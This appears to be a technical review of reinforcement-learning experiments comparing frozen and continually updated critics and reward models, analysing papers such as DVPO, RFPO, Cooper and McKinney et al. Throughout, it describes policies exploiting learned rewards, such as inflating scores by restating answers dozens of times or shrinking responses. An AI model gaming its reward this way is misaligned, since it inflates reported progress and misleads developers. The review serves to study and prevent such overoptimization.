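Freezing can also lower performance when the critic doesn't supply the reward. *No More Stale Feedback* describes a method called ECHO, in which the critic gives written advice. The policy attempts a task, and an external reward model scores the attempt. The critic then writes eight critiques, and the policy tries again with each one. The policy learns from the scores of the new attempts, while the critic learns from how much its critiques raised the scores.

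The researchers then froze the critic and left everything else unchanged. The table gives scores for a policy with 4 billion parameters. The runs without a critic used GRPO, an algorithm whose baseline is the average score of several responses to the same problem.

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Co-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
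| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Search questions | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

Freezing the critic lowered scores by 8.3 points on average. The paper reports 9.25, which doesn't match its own scores. On the science tasks, training with the frozen critic gave worse results than training with no critic, and the same happened with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

The policy could not exploit this critic in the sense used so far, because the external reward model still scored every attempt. The paper attributes the loss to staleness. Early in training, the policy makes coarse mistakes that general advice can fix, but its later mistakes are subtler. On the shopping task, the frozen critic kept up at first and fell behind later, which fits this explanation.

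But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of staleness. By default the critic starts as the same base model as the policy, so freezing it from the start apparently also removed all its training in writing critiques. A cleaner test would freeze the critic partway through training and compare it with one that kept learning.

### Retraining reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from people's comparisons of short clips of an agent's behaviour. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, which froze the reward, the agents did poorly. On the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

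Developers of language models have also updated the reward model during training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Bai and colleagues in 2022 both trained in rounds. The updated policy generated new responses, people labelled them, the developers retrained the reward model, and the policy was trained again. They did this because a reward model trained only on the initial policy's mostly poor responses becomes unreliable on better ones. The drawback is that every round requires a new set of human labels.

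*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated these rounds with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting the policy from its original parameters in each round was the most reliable choice. One likely reason is that a policy carried over from the previous round has already moved toward the old reward model's errors, some of which may survive retraining. Restarting also discards progress, and the paper notes that it leaves less room for optimization.

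The reward model is still frozen within each round, so it needs enough data to stay reliable while the policy trains against it. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) also trained over three rounds and examined a process reward model fitted to 10,000 attempts. The scores this model gave on validation tasks kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers considered two possible causes, policy drift and too few attempts in the training data, and controlled for drift to study the second.

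In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model at every step instead of between rounds. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved mathematics problems, and the reward model scored each solution using the reference answer. Training collapsed near step 120 when the reward model was fixed, but remained stable when it was updated. Average accuracy with updates was only 0.54 points higher than with a rule-based checker, so the main benefit was avoiding the collapse.

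The collapse occurred even though the fixed reward model scored 89.42 percent on a test of judging answers, better than other models of its size. The model also had access to the correct answer, which ought to make it harder to exploit than a reward model given only the problem.

Hong and colleagues update the reward model differently from Han and colleagues. For each problem, they take one of the policy's responses that the checker accepts as correct and have another language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original higher than the rewrite. They don't use the policy's rejected responses as wrong examples, because the checker rejects many correct ones. In their test, 345 of the 360 responses the checker accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses.

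The reward model therefore never trains directly on an incorrect response that it scored highly. If the policy learned to raise its score with an odd phrase, the phrase would enter training only if it also appeared in a correct response. The rewritten version of that response might well keep the phrase. If it did, the pair would teach the reward model that the phrase doesn't determine correctness. When no response to a problem passes the checker, the reward model learns nothing from that problem. The method can therefore keep a working policy from drifting into errors, but it can do little once the policy has collapsed.

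### Updating token scores from final outcomes

Updating a process reward model is harder because someone has to label individual steps. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) argues that the cost of this labeling makes such models especially vulnerable to exploitation. Its method, PRIME, updates the model during training using only the final outcomes of the policy's own responses.

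PRIME trains a second language model, π_φ, and reads a score for each token from how far that model's probability has moved from the reference model's:

$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_t r_t}}.$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, s_t is the text before it, and β sets the scale. If the token scores in a response add up to 2, the predicted chance of success is 88 percent. If a checker then finds that the response is wrong, training lowers the sum.

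Training a critic on an outcome corrects only the sum of its token scores. Two tokens with scores of 1 and 1 give the same prediction, and so the same loss, as two tokens with scores of 5 and −3. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies this as a mismatch, since developers train the model on whole responses but use its scores for partial ones. New outcomes can reveal that a response is overrated as a whole without showing which token's score is too high. The individual scores become better determined over many responses that share some tokens and not others, but this isn't guaranteed in a given run.

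PRIME also gives the policy the true outcome directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the advantage combines the token scores with the checker's result, and the baseline comes from the other responses to the same problem. Freezing the token scores would therefore remove only one of the two ways true outcomes reach the policy. Comparing fixed and updated scores in PRIME is a milder test than the Game24 test, where the frozen critic was the only signal.

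### Frozen rewards and new policies

A reward that worked well while it was being updated may fail once it is frozen. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training new Atari agents on frozen rewards that had been learned alongside an earlier agent. The new agents sometimes behaved badly even though the earlier agent had behaved well.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied these failures in more detail. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, using preferences simulated from a known true reward. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random parameters.

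On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of data collection, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training, up to 8 million steps in total instead of 1 million, produced a better first policy but a worse second one. With 8 million steps, the comparisons came mostly from good behaviour, whereas with 1 million the comparisons also covered bad and middling behaviour. They suggest that data from mostly good behaviour contains too little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy has to learn.

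This failure may not be exploitation, because a reward model that guides a new policy poorly early in training could cause the low true return without overrating anything. A second experiment does show overrated states. In a small two-room environment, the true reward was for staying in the inside room. The first policy mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data about the outside room and sometimes assigned it very high rewards. As a result, some of the new policies earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the one before it. The first policy performed about the same with one reward model or five, so its performance would not have revealed the problem.

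Updating a critic during training corrects it on the behavior that one policy produces. A policy that starts elsewhere or searches more thoroughly can find errors that the first policy never reached. A developer who co-trains a critic with one policy and then freezes it for another run therefore can't assume that the new policy won't exploit it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, got better results from a similar test. They started with a flawed human-written reward and learned a correction to it. In each round, they trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and updated the correction. Their loss discourages changes where the original reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the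 worse behaviour's reward over raising the better one's.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies from scratch in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. The new policies were close to optimal in all three. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies performed as well or better, but the insulin policy got worse once training went well beyond the length used during the repair. They recommend training a new policy for no longer than the policies used to repair the reward were trained.

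The results may differ from McKinney and colleagues' because each comparison paired the current policy with a reference policy that behaved quite differently, so the data covered both good and bad behaviour. That fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation, but the tasks and methods also differed, and the retraining results average only three random seeds. The insulin result also shows that a reward can still work after the policy changes but fail under more optimization.

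### When updated critics fail

Refitting the critic on fresh outcomes does not always prevent a collapse, as Han and colleagues' other runs on Game24 show. The starting policy's accuracy was about 44 percent.

| Critic | Correlation with outcomes before policy training | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, final component refitted | 0.93 | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Standard, frozen | 0.93 | 49.3% | 0.5% |
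| Standard, all parameters refitted | 0.93 | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Main network not trained as a critic first | 0.65 | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Missing the model's latest estimate of the response | 0.53 | 47.0% | 12.9% |
| Random starting parameters | 0.43 | 37.9% | 4.1% |

The last three critics received new outcomes throughout training, but their policies still collapsed. Only the final component of each critic could change, and it relied on features from the rest of the network, which was frozen. If those features didn't distinguish good states from bad ones, new outcomes couldn't make the critic do so.

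Refitting all of the critic's parameters prevented the collapse, but the peak was only 0.4 points higher than with the frozen critic. Preventing exploitation therefore doesn't guarantee that the critic gives useful guidance. Han and colleagues suggest that changing the whole critic keeps shifting the policy's target, although they don't test this explanation directly.

Checking the critic on fresh data doesn't catch every problem. On Sudoku, both critic designs that Han and colleagues compared continued to separate successes from failures well, but both policies began to get worse early in training. The check covers only one stage of the generation process, while the policy follows the critic's slope at many stages. It also tests only how the critic ranks responses, not its slope.

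*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, 2026) reports the most abrupt failure, in drug dosing for a simulated tumour. Dimitrov and Spigler wrote a rule-based controller that cured the simulated patient, then trained a policy to imitate it. The imitating policy achieved a lasting cure with all 30 random seeds. They then trained it further with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic on the policy's own experience while the policy learns to raise the critic's output. The cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 gradient steps.

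Changing the strength of SAC's bonus for random behaviour made no difference. TD3, a related algorithm without that bonus, failed in the same way, as did a version of SAC with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. The resulting policies gave a steady low dose that kept the tumour stable without curing it.

Dimitrov and Spigler attribute the policy's collapse to the critic. They tested a collapsed policy's critic on the states from the controller's successful treatment. In 96 percent of those states, the critic assigned a higher value to the collapsed policy's dose than to the controller's.

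That finding is weaker than it looks because Q measures the return from one action followed by the policy's usual behaviour. After a single correct dose, the collapsed policy would go back to its low dose and the patient would not be cured, so the critic could be right that the correct dose brings no benefit for this policy. To show the critic was wrong, Dimitrov and Spigler would need to compare its predictions with the returns that followed each dose. They also examined the critic only after the collapse, and they acknowledge that their evidence does not prove the critic caused the collapse.

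The timing suggests a simpler problem. The paper describes training the policy by imitation before SAC begins, but no similar training for the critic. If the critic started from random parameters, it had received at most a few thousand updates when it began to guide an already excellent policy. In a comparable situation, Han and colleagues also used a randomly initialized critic, and training never improved on the starting policy. At the start of training, a good frozen critic may be safer than a poor one that is still learning.

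Updating the reward can also make progress erratic. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, several competing methods got worse or swung between good and bad policies as they collected more preferences. This happened because a small change in the reward could produce a very different policy. A developer who stops such a run at an arbitrary round might get a bad policy even if the reward has improved on average.

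### How long each run lasted

Han and colleagues found that the policy exploited the frozen critic sooner, measured in training steps, than the refitted one, which it did not visibly exploit in 1,500 iterations. They didn't report KL divergence, so their results don't show whether the frozen critic also failed after a smaller change in the policy. The step counts in the table below are not comparable between papers because update sizes differ greatly.

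| Experiment | What was frozen | Source of truth | Optimizer | Peak | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, frozen | Whole critic | Checker, before policy training only | Critic's gradient with AdamW | 49.3%, early in the run | Exploited within a few hundred updates, 0.5% at the end |
| Han and colleagues, refitted | All but the critic's final component | Checker, 32 new responses per iteration | Critic's gradient with AdamW | 58.2% | None in 1,500 iterations |
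| Hong and colleagues, fixed | Reward model | Labels from before policy training, and reference answers | GRPO | Before step 120 | Near step 120 |
| Hong and colleagues, updated | Nothing | Rule-based checker throughout | GRPO | Slightly above training on the checker alone | None reported |
| *No More Stale Feedback* | Critic that writes advice | External reward for every attempt | GRPO | Slower gains later in training | None, but lower final scores |
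| McKinney and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Reward learned with an earlier policy | Simulated preferences, before freezing | SAC | Low true return after long co-training | No clear rise and fall |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, insulin | Repaired reward | Simulated preferences, before freezing | PPO | Near-optimal at the length used for the repair | Decline with much longer training |
| Dimitrov and Spigler | Nothing | Simulator's reward throughout | SAC or TD3 | 100% cured at the start | 0% within 1,000 gradient steps |

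## Training language models with a frozen token-level critic

DVPO and RFPO both train a language model on the output of a frozen token-level critic, which is arrangement (c). Their papers report results about as good as PPO's, although the flow model of Han and colleagues collapsed under the same arrangement. DVPO weights every token by the critic's value for it, while RFPO rewards a whole response with the critic's value at its last token.

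### How DVPO works

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a critic on preference data before policy training begins, then freeze it and use it in place of both the reward model and PPO's own critic. They do this because PPO's critic learns nothing new about people's preferences from a frozen reward model.

The critic estimates Q(τ, s, a), where s is the text so far, a is the next token, and τ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions. The sample is there to show what kind of policy is writing, so that one critic can serve many policies. The training data come from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several models answered the same prompts and each answer has a score. The critic learns the score at the last token and works backwards by bootstrapping, with the target

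$$r_t + \gamma\,Q(\tau, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where r is zero before the last token and γ is 1. The policy then trains with PPO's clipped update, using the critic's output directly as the advantage:

$$\hat A_t = Q(\tau, s_t, a_t).$$

This formula has no baseline, which adds noise but no bias.

If the critic's values were exactly right for the starting policy, DVPO would resemble the one-step offline methods, which choose each action as if the old policy will make all the later choices. But an error about any intermediate prefix changes the update for the token that led to it, so critic errors can distort the updates for all 500 tokens of a 500-token response. RFPO sets λ to 1, so errors about intermediate prefixes only add noise, and only an error about the end of the response can bias the update.

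DVPO therefore needs a critic that can compare individual tokens. Huang and colleagues illustrate theirs with the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" One response begins "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". The critic gives "not" a value of 0.21 in the correct response and "is" a value of −0.62 in the incorrect one, which they present as the critic penalizing the mistake. But the responses are identical up to and including "is", and the critic gives that word −0.26 in the correct response. A critic that reads from left to right should give identical text the same value. The sample τ may have differed between the two responses, but then the gap doesn't come from the responses themselves.

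*Bringing Value Models Back* found a similar weakness in standard critics for mathematics. Such a critic picked the best of eight possible next segments of a solution 20 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

### The equivalence lemma

Huang and colleagues support DVPO with a lemma about two ways of getting a value function from the same preference data. One way trains a reward model and derives its value function, Q^R. The other trains a value model, Q_ψ, directly. The lemma assumes that on the data distribution the reward model is within ε_R of the true reward and both value functions are within ε_Q of the true Q of the current policy. It also assumes that no new rewards arrive. Then the two policy gradients satisfy

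$$\big\|\nabla J_{Q^R} - \nabla J_{Q_\psi}\big\| \le \kappa(\epsilon_R, \epsilon_Q),$$

where κ shrinks to zero as the errors do. The proof is short. Two estimates that are both close to the truth are close to each other, so the advantages they give are close, and so are the gradients.

The gradients average over text from the current policy, but the error bounds hold only on the preference data. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and both value functions are within 0.05 of the truth on the data. They then differ by at most 0.1 on the data, but could differ by as much as 2 outside it. If 1 percent of the policy's tokens lie outside the data, the average difference is at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.12. If 20 percent do, the bound rises to 0.48. A policy that learns to exploit the critic's errors outside the data raises this percentage, and the lemma doesn't limit the increase.

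Eisenstein and colleagues found large disagreements between reward models that came from different pretraining runs but were about equally accurate on held-out data.

The true Q also changes whenever the policy changes, so a frozen critic would have to stay within ε_Q of each new Q. The input τ is meant to make this possible, but the lemma assumes that it does. A corollary in the paper has the same problem. It gives DVPO the same guarantee of steady improvement as PPO if the critic's error is bounded, but that bound would have to hold for every policy that training produces.

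Even if the lemma held everywhere, it would only show that a frozen critic guides a policy as well as a frozen reward model does, and policies exploit frozen reward models too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DVPO relies on preference data that cover the relevant responses, and they suggest periodically refreshing the critic with new data.

### DVPO's results against PPO

The table gives the scores of the starting model, PPO and DVPO, in that order. MT-Bench scores range from 0 to 10, and scores on the other two benchmarks are win rates in percent. An AI judge grades the responses in all three.

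| Starting model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned from base | 5.22 / 5.33 / 5.73 | 10.4 / 13.5 / 15.1 | 8.19 / 11.54 / 12.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned from base | 4.87 / 4.98 / 5.01 | 10.3 / 11.7 / 11.8 | 9.79 / 11.14 / 11.33 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.60 / 6.55 / 6.79 | 12.6 / 19.4 / 24.7 | 17.11 / 19.62 / 27.43 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.90 / 7.55 / 7.72 | 20.6 / 36.3 / 39.2 | 34.38 / 34.98 / 42.59 |

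DVPO beat PPO in all twelve comparisons, though by very little on the second model. It cut the time per training step from 23 to 13 seconds on the 3-billion-parameter model. Both methods trained on a fixed learned score, since the PPO runs used a frozen reward model. The results therefore don't show how DVPO compares with training against a critic that is refitted on new human judgments.

The DVPO results also don't show when exploitation begins. The paper plots reward over the course of training, but not benchmark scores. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, DVPO's reward peaked at about 800 steps and PPO's at 1,250. Huang and colleagues interpret this as faster learning, but a policy that exploited its critic sooner could produce the same curve. Only benchmark scores from several points in training would show which explanation is right. Their runs also included a KL penalty. Cutting its weight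 from 0.05 to 0.01 didn't cause a collapse, but they report no run without the penalty.

Huang and colleagues also tested how often each critic gives the better of two answers a higher value. On UltraFeedback, the frozen 8-billion-parameter critic was right 68.1 percent of the time and PPO's critic 60.6 percent. On prompts from a different dataset, the figures were 63.3 and 57.5 percent. They conclude that the frozen critic is robust to changes in the data. But this doesn't show that it resists exploitation, because the test changes the prompts rather than using responses from a policy trained against the critic. The comparison also puts PPO's critic at a disadvantage, because that critic learns to predict the scores of its own policy's responses.

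### RFPO's critic

Li and colleagues measured in much more detail what happens after freezing. Their policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved mathematics problems. From a single PPO run with a checker, they took the policy at step 700 and the critic at step 800, then continued training the policy without the checker. With λ and the discount both at 1, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \hat r - V(s_t),$$

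where r̂ is a reward computed from the critic's value at the last token. If a response hits the length limit, the critic scores it where it stops.

The critic was good at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Across responses from ten stages of the PPO run, it scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one 96 percent of the time. When both responses were to the same problem, the figure was 84 percent. It was lower because the critic's scores partly reflect how hard the problem is, which doesn't help separate responses to the same problem.

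The critic's overall and within-problem performance differ most early in a response. After 256 tokens, its score separated eventual successes from failures 96 percent of the time overall, but only 53 percent of the time among responses to the same problem, which is barely better than chance. The within-problem figure took about 4,000 tokens to reach 84 percent. These early scores would give almost no useful guidance for choosing between tokens, but RFPO uses them only as a baseline, where they do no harm.

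### Correcting for length

The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those at the length limit. Most of this decline was legitimate, because accuracy also fell, from 92 to 14 percent. But the score still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 among correct responses before the limit, and from 0.37 to 0.17 among incorrect ones. This remaining decline is a bias that a policy can exploit by writing shorter responses.

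To remove the bias without removing the legitimate decline, Li and colleagues had a checker mark 512 responses and split them into ten groups by length. For each group, they measured how far the average score of its correct responses was from the average of all correct responses. They did the same for incorrect responses and used the mean of the two differences as the correction, b. For example, if short correct responses score 0.10 above the average for correct responses, and short incorrect responses score 0.14 above the average for incorrect ones, b is 0.12 for short responses. Using the average score of all short responses instead would also have subtracted the part of their score that comes from being correct more often.

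The reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > 0.5215\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where v is the critic's value at the last token and ℓ is the length. They chose the threshold so that the rule accepts the same percentage of the 512 responses as the checker, 53.5 percent. The rule agreed with the checker on 93.4 percent of them. A threshold of this kind has to fit the particular critic. Across nine checkpoints from the same PPO run, the best threshold on the raw score ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, even though later checkpoints generally ranked responses better.

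The correction slightly worsens the critic's ranking. The corrected score still falls as correct responses get longer, and it now rises as incorrect ones get longer.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the rule to see what each contributes. The shared starting policy scored 21.2 percent on AIME 2026, a competition with 30 problems. The earlier critic in the first row came from a different policy and critic pair, and that run also had a higher length limit.

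| Reward | Steps | Change in response length | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, earlier critic | 256 | −73% by step 100 | Down 17 points by step 100 and 32 by step 230 |
| Raw score, main critic | 87 | −35% | AIME peaks at 23.8, ends at 17.1 |
| Raw score with a threshold of 0.6 | 100 | −20% | Down 4 points |
| Length-corrected score, no threshold | 257 | +34% | AIME peaks at 29.2, ends at 16.2 |
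| Length-corrected score with threshold | 310 to 378 | Within 13% | AIME averages 22.1 over the last ten evaluations |

In the first run, the critic's average score was 0.19 above the policy's true accuracy at the start and 0.70 above it by step 100. The policy had nearly stopped reasoning, and the critic rated its short answers highly.

### A higher peak, then a collapse

In the run with the length-corrected score and no threshold, the frozen critic took the policy to a peak of 29.2 percent at step 110 before the run failed, well above the 25.0 percent that PPO reached with the checker. The peak is partly luck, since it is the best of many evaluations on 30 problems. After correcting for this, Li and colleagues estimate the peak at 25.7 percent, compared with 21.4 to 22.7 percent for the runs with a threshold.

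The policy then learned to keep restating its answer. It stated its answer an average of 1.8 times per response at the start, 4.1 times at the peak and 68 times by step 250. The share of responses with unfinished reasoning rose from 25% to 91%, and almost every response reached the length limit. Very little of the text was repeated word for word.

Most of the usual warning signs did not appear. The critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the policy's accuracy on the training problems throughout the run, and the randomness of the policy's choices barely changed. At step 250, the critic still scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one 93 percent of the time. Only held-out accuracy and the number of restatements clearly tracked the damage. A critic can evidently rank responses well overall while the policy exploits it, especially when much of that ranking reflects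 problem difficulty.

The size of the length correction suggests how this happened. In this run, it subtracted 0.108 from the scores of the shortest responses and added 0.129 to those of the longest, a total difference of 0.237. The typical gap between a correct and an incorrect response was only slightly larger, at 0.256. For ordinary long responses, the added score offsets the lower raw score that the critic gives to long text. But a policy that learns to write more without lowering its raw score keeps the full benefit of the correction. Restating the answer may have had this effect, although Li and colleagues didn't test this directly.

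The other runs fit this explanation. Four of them, all without a threshold, used different strengths of length correction. Responses became 35 percent shorter with no correction and 4 percent shorter with a weak one, but 13 percent longer with a medium one and 34 percent longer with a strong one. Accuracy peaked and then declined in every run, and only the run with the weak correction finished above the starting policy's 21.2 percent. A further run with the strong correction used group averages instead of the critic as the baseline. Its accuracy reached a similar peak of 28.3 percent and ended at 15.8 percent, and its responses hit the length limit about 80 steps sooner.

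### Why a threshold removes most of the incentive

Suppose two correct responses to a problem have corrected scores of 0.70 and 0.90, and the second scores higher only because it restates its answer. If the score is the reward, the second response's advantage is 0.20 larger, so updates favour restating for as long as it raises the score. If the score is instead thresholded at 0.52, both responses receive a reward of 1, and restating adds nothing. Two incorrect responses that score 0.1 and 0.4 both receive 0, so the update doesn't favour the second.

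This works only if the reward is flat above the threshold, so an upper limit alone isn't enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent trained on F1, which measures partial overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one and can't exceed 1. The agent's F1 held at 0.50 while the percentage of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9, because the agent could still earn partial credit for wrong answers.

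A threshold also concentrates the incentive on crossing it. An incorrect response that scores 0.45 earns a full point if a change of style adds 0.1. The raw score favours brevity, so shortening a response can raise its score enough to pass, which explains why the threshold of 0.6 on the raw score didn't stop responses from getting shorter. Removing the length bias leaves fewer easy ways to cross the threshold.

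When rewards are binary, every response to a problem can earn the same reward. A method that uses the group's average reward as its baseline then gets no training signal from that problem. RFPO still gets a signal because it subtracts the critic's prediction instead. If the critic gives a prefix a 30 percent chance of success and the response passes, the advantage is 0.7, even if every other response also passes.

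### The drift that remains

Li and colleagues trained with the full rule three times, for 310, 324 and 378 steps, and no run collapsed. But at the start, the rule accepted 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more responses than the checker marked correct, and by step 300 the gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points.

Over the same period, the policy's true success rate on the training problems rose by only 1 or 2 points, from about 52 percent to between 53 and 54. The acceptance rate rose by 5 or 6 points, so roughly 4 of those points were not real improvement. The exploitation was slow, but a developer who saw only the reward would have thought the policy had improved several times as much as it had.

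Li and colleagues applied the frozen critic to new responses throughout training in two of these runs and found no significant trend in its ability to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. But the best threshold moved, ranging from 0.33 to 0.64 across the stable runs. A threshold that suited the starting policy accepts more incorrect responses once the policy has moved toward text that the critic scores highly.

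Measuring this kind of drift doesn't take many labels. If the rule and the checker disagree on about a tenth of responses, labeling 512 new ones would estimate the excess with a standard error of about 1.4 points, small enough to detect an excess of 5 points. A developer could then adjust the threshold without retraining the critic. Li and colleagues fitted their threshold once and never changed it.

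### Mixing in true labels

Li and colleagues also tried using the checker for a random half of the responses and the frozen critic for the rest. By step 300, the reward exceeded the true success rate by 1.3 points overall and by 2.6 points on the responses that the critic scored. The drift on those responses was about half as large as in the runs without labels, even though the critic was the same.

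Labeling some responses also discourages the policy from exploiting the critic on the others. Without labels, an incorrect response that the critic accepts gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct one, so training doesn't favor the correct one. If the checker scores a random half of the responses, the incorrect response gets 0.5 on average and the correct one still gets 1. The policy can't predict which responses the checker will score, so this difference affects everything it writes.

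The policy with half the labels performed about as well as the others. It averaged 41.3 percent across four benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for PPO with the checker and 41.1 for one of the runs without labels. Li and colleagues ran this condition only once and didn't try any other proportion, so the results don't show how few labels would be enough.

### When the length limit changes

A critic's values also depend on the conditions under which the policy writes. Li and colleagues cut the length limit for training responses from 5,120 tokens to 1,024 and used the critic's raw score as the reward. Only 0.7 percent of responses could finish within the limit. The critic's average score was about 0.4 above the true success rate from the first step, and only 21 percent of the responses it scored above 0.5215 were correct.

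Li and colleagues cut long responses off at 1,024 tokens and used the critic to predict which ones would have ended correctly. Of those it accepted, 88 percent did. This less demanding test alone would have missed the problem, because the critic had learned to predict whether a response would succeed if it could continue. Under the real limit, responses couldn't continue, so the same predictions were wrong.

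During training, success within the short limit rose from 5.5 to 19.3 percent, while accuracy with a limit of 12,288 tokens fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent. Li and colleagues treat this as a failure of the critic, but the policy improved at the task it practised. A policy trained on the checker's results under the same limit might also have learned to reason too briefly, but they didn't run that comparison.

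A moderate limit of 4,096 tokens did not cause this problem, although about half of the training responses were unfinished. After Li and colleagues refitted the correction and the threshold for this limit, average held-out accuracy was 47.6 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for PPO with the checker under the same limit.

### One update per batch

Many of the group's earlier runs failed for a reason unrelated to exploitation. Li and colleagues reviewed 74 runs, some trained on the checker and some on learned rewards. They counted a run as failed if the randomness of the policy's choices collapsed or grew out of control. When they made several updates on each batch, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, none of them among the 25 that used 1,024 responses per batch.

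Li and colleagues conclude that large, noisy updates caused the instability that others have blamed on critics. The evidence is suggestive, but the runs also differed in their starting policies, length limits and rewards. The runs with the final reward were in the most stable group. With one update per batch, PPO's clipping rule never activates, so it can't explain the stability.

Stability in this sense also doesn't prevent exploitation. The run that restated its answers 68 times counts as stable because the policy remained about as random as before. But with smaller updates, the policy needs more steps to reach outputs that the critic scores incorrectly, so it may have changed less in the 300 steps of these runs than it would have in 300 steps with larger updates.

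### How much the match with PPO shows

RFPO matched PPO partly because neither improved the policy much. The starting policy had already trained with the checker for 700 steps and averaged 40.0 percent across the four benchmarks. PPO added 1.8 points and RFPO added 1.1. On the training problems, PPO's success rate rose by 3.6 points and RFPO's by 1 or 2. A frozen critic that hardly improved the policy at all would also have come close to PPO on this test.

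The critic's task was also unusually easy because it had been trained on responses from the same PPO run up to step 800, including those from the policy's next 100 steps of improvement. A critic frozen earlier, or taken from another model, would have to score responses less like those in its training data. All the experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the main result comes from three runs of a single condition.

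The comparison changes both the source of the reward and whether the critic keeps training. With λ at 1, the baseline shouldn't bias the update, so the change of reward probably matters more. Li and colleagues didn't include a run in which the critic supplied the reward and was also refitted on new outcomes, so their results don't show whether freezing the critic made the policy exploit it sooner.

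Freezing the critic cut the computation for a 300-step run from 388 GPU-hours to 281. Training the critic had taken about 939 GPU-hours, although that run also produced the starting policy. If all of those hours are attributed to the critic, it would take about nine runs with the frozen critic to save as much computation as its training used. Reusing it that often would mean training new policies against it, which the experiments of McKinney and colleagues suggest is risky.

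### What the critic has seen

A frozen critic can't learn from new responses to fill gaps in its training data, so the range of responses it was trained on matters more than it would for a critic that keeps training. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow the starting policy's responses can be. Of its 35-billion-parameter model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0 percent were correct at the start and 61.8 percent were correct after 1,600 updates. A critic trained only on the early responses could learn to predict that long responses fail. If it were then frozen, it would keep scoring them low after the policy had learned to answer correctly at that length. The length bias in RFPO's critic may have a similar cause, since few of the longest responses it was trained on were correct.

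Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained one critic on responses from policies of different strengths and another on responses from the starting policy alone. Both critics continued to learn during policy training. The first made better predictions early on, but the second gradually caught up. The final policy trained with the first critic averaged 80.78 percent across seven benchmarks, compared with 79.86 percent for the other. This gap is small, and variety may not be its only cause, because the first critic also trained on five times as many responses.

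More varied training data seems to help when the amount of data is fixed, at least for robots. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared attempts by an early version of a robot policy, which behaved in more varied ways, with the same number of attempts by the final version. A model trained on the early version's attempts predicted the results of actions more accurately on both tasks, and the paper reports a similar pattern for critics. More data of the same kind may not be enough, as it wasn't for the flow model's frozen critic.

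Skipping this stage leaves a critic that at first predicts worse than a constant guess. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started a critic from the policy's own parameters and gave it only ten warm-up steps. Its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant guess, was then about −3 on mathematics and −5 on problems that required a programming tool. The critic kept learning and passed zero within about 40 steps, which a critic frozen at step 10 could not have done. At step 100, the mathematics policy was still 9.9 points behind one trained without a critic, and the tool-using policy was 6.0 points behind. By step 500, the mathematics policy was 1.7 points behind and the tool-using policy was 1.4 points ahead.

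The poor start doesn't explain the whole delay, because the mathematics policy fell behind mainly after step 50, when the critic's predictions were already better than a constant guess. Bai and colleagues were reproducing the method of Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), who reported in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that the critic needed a large amount of pretraining.

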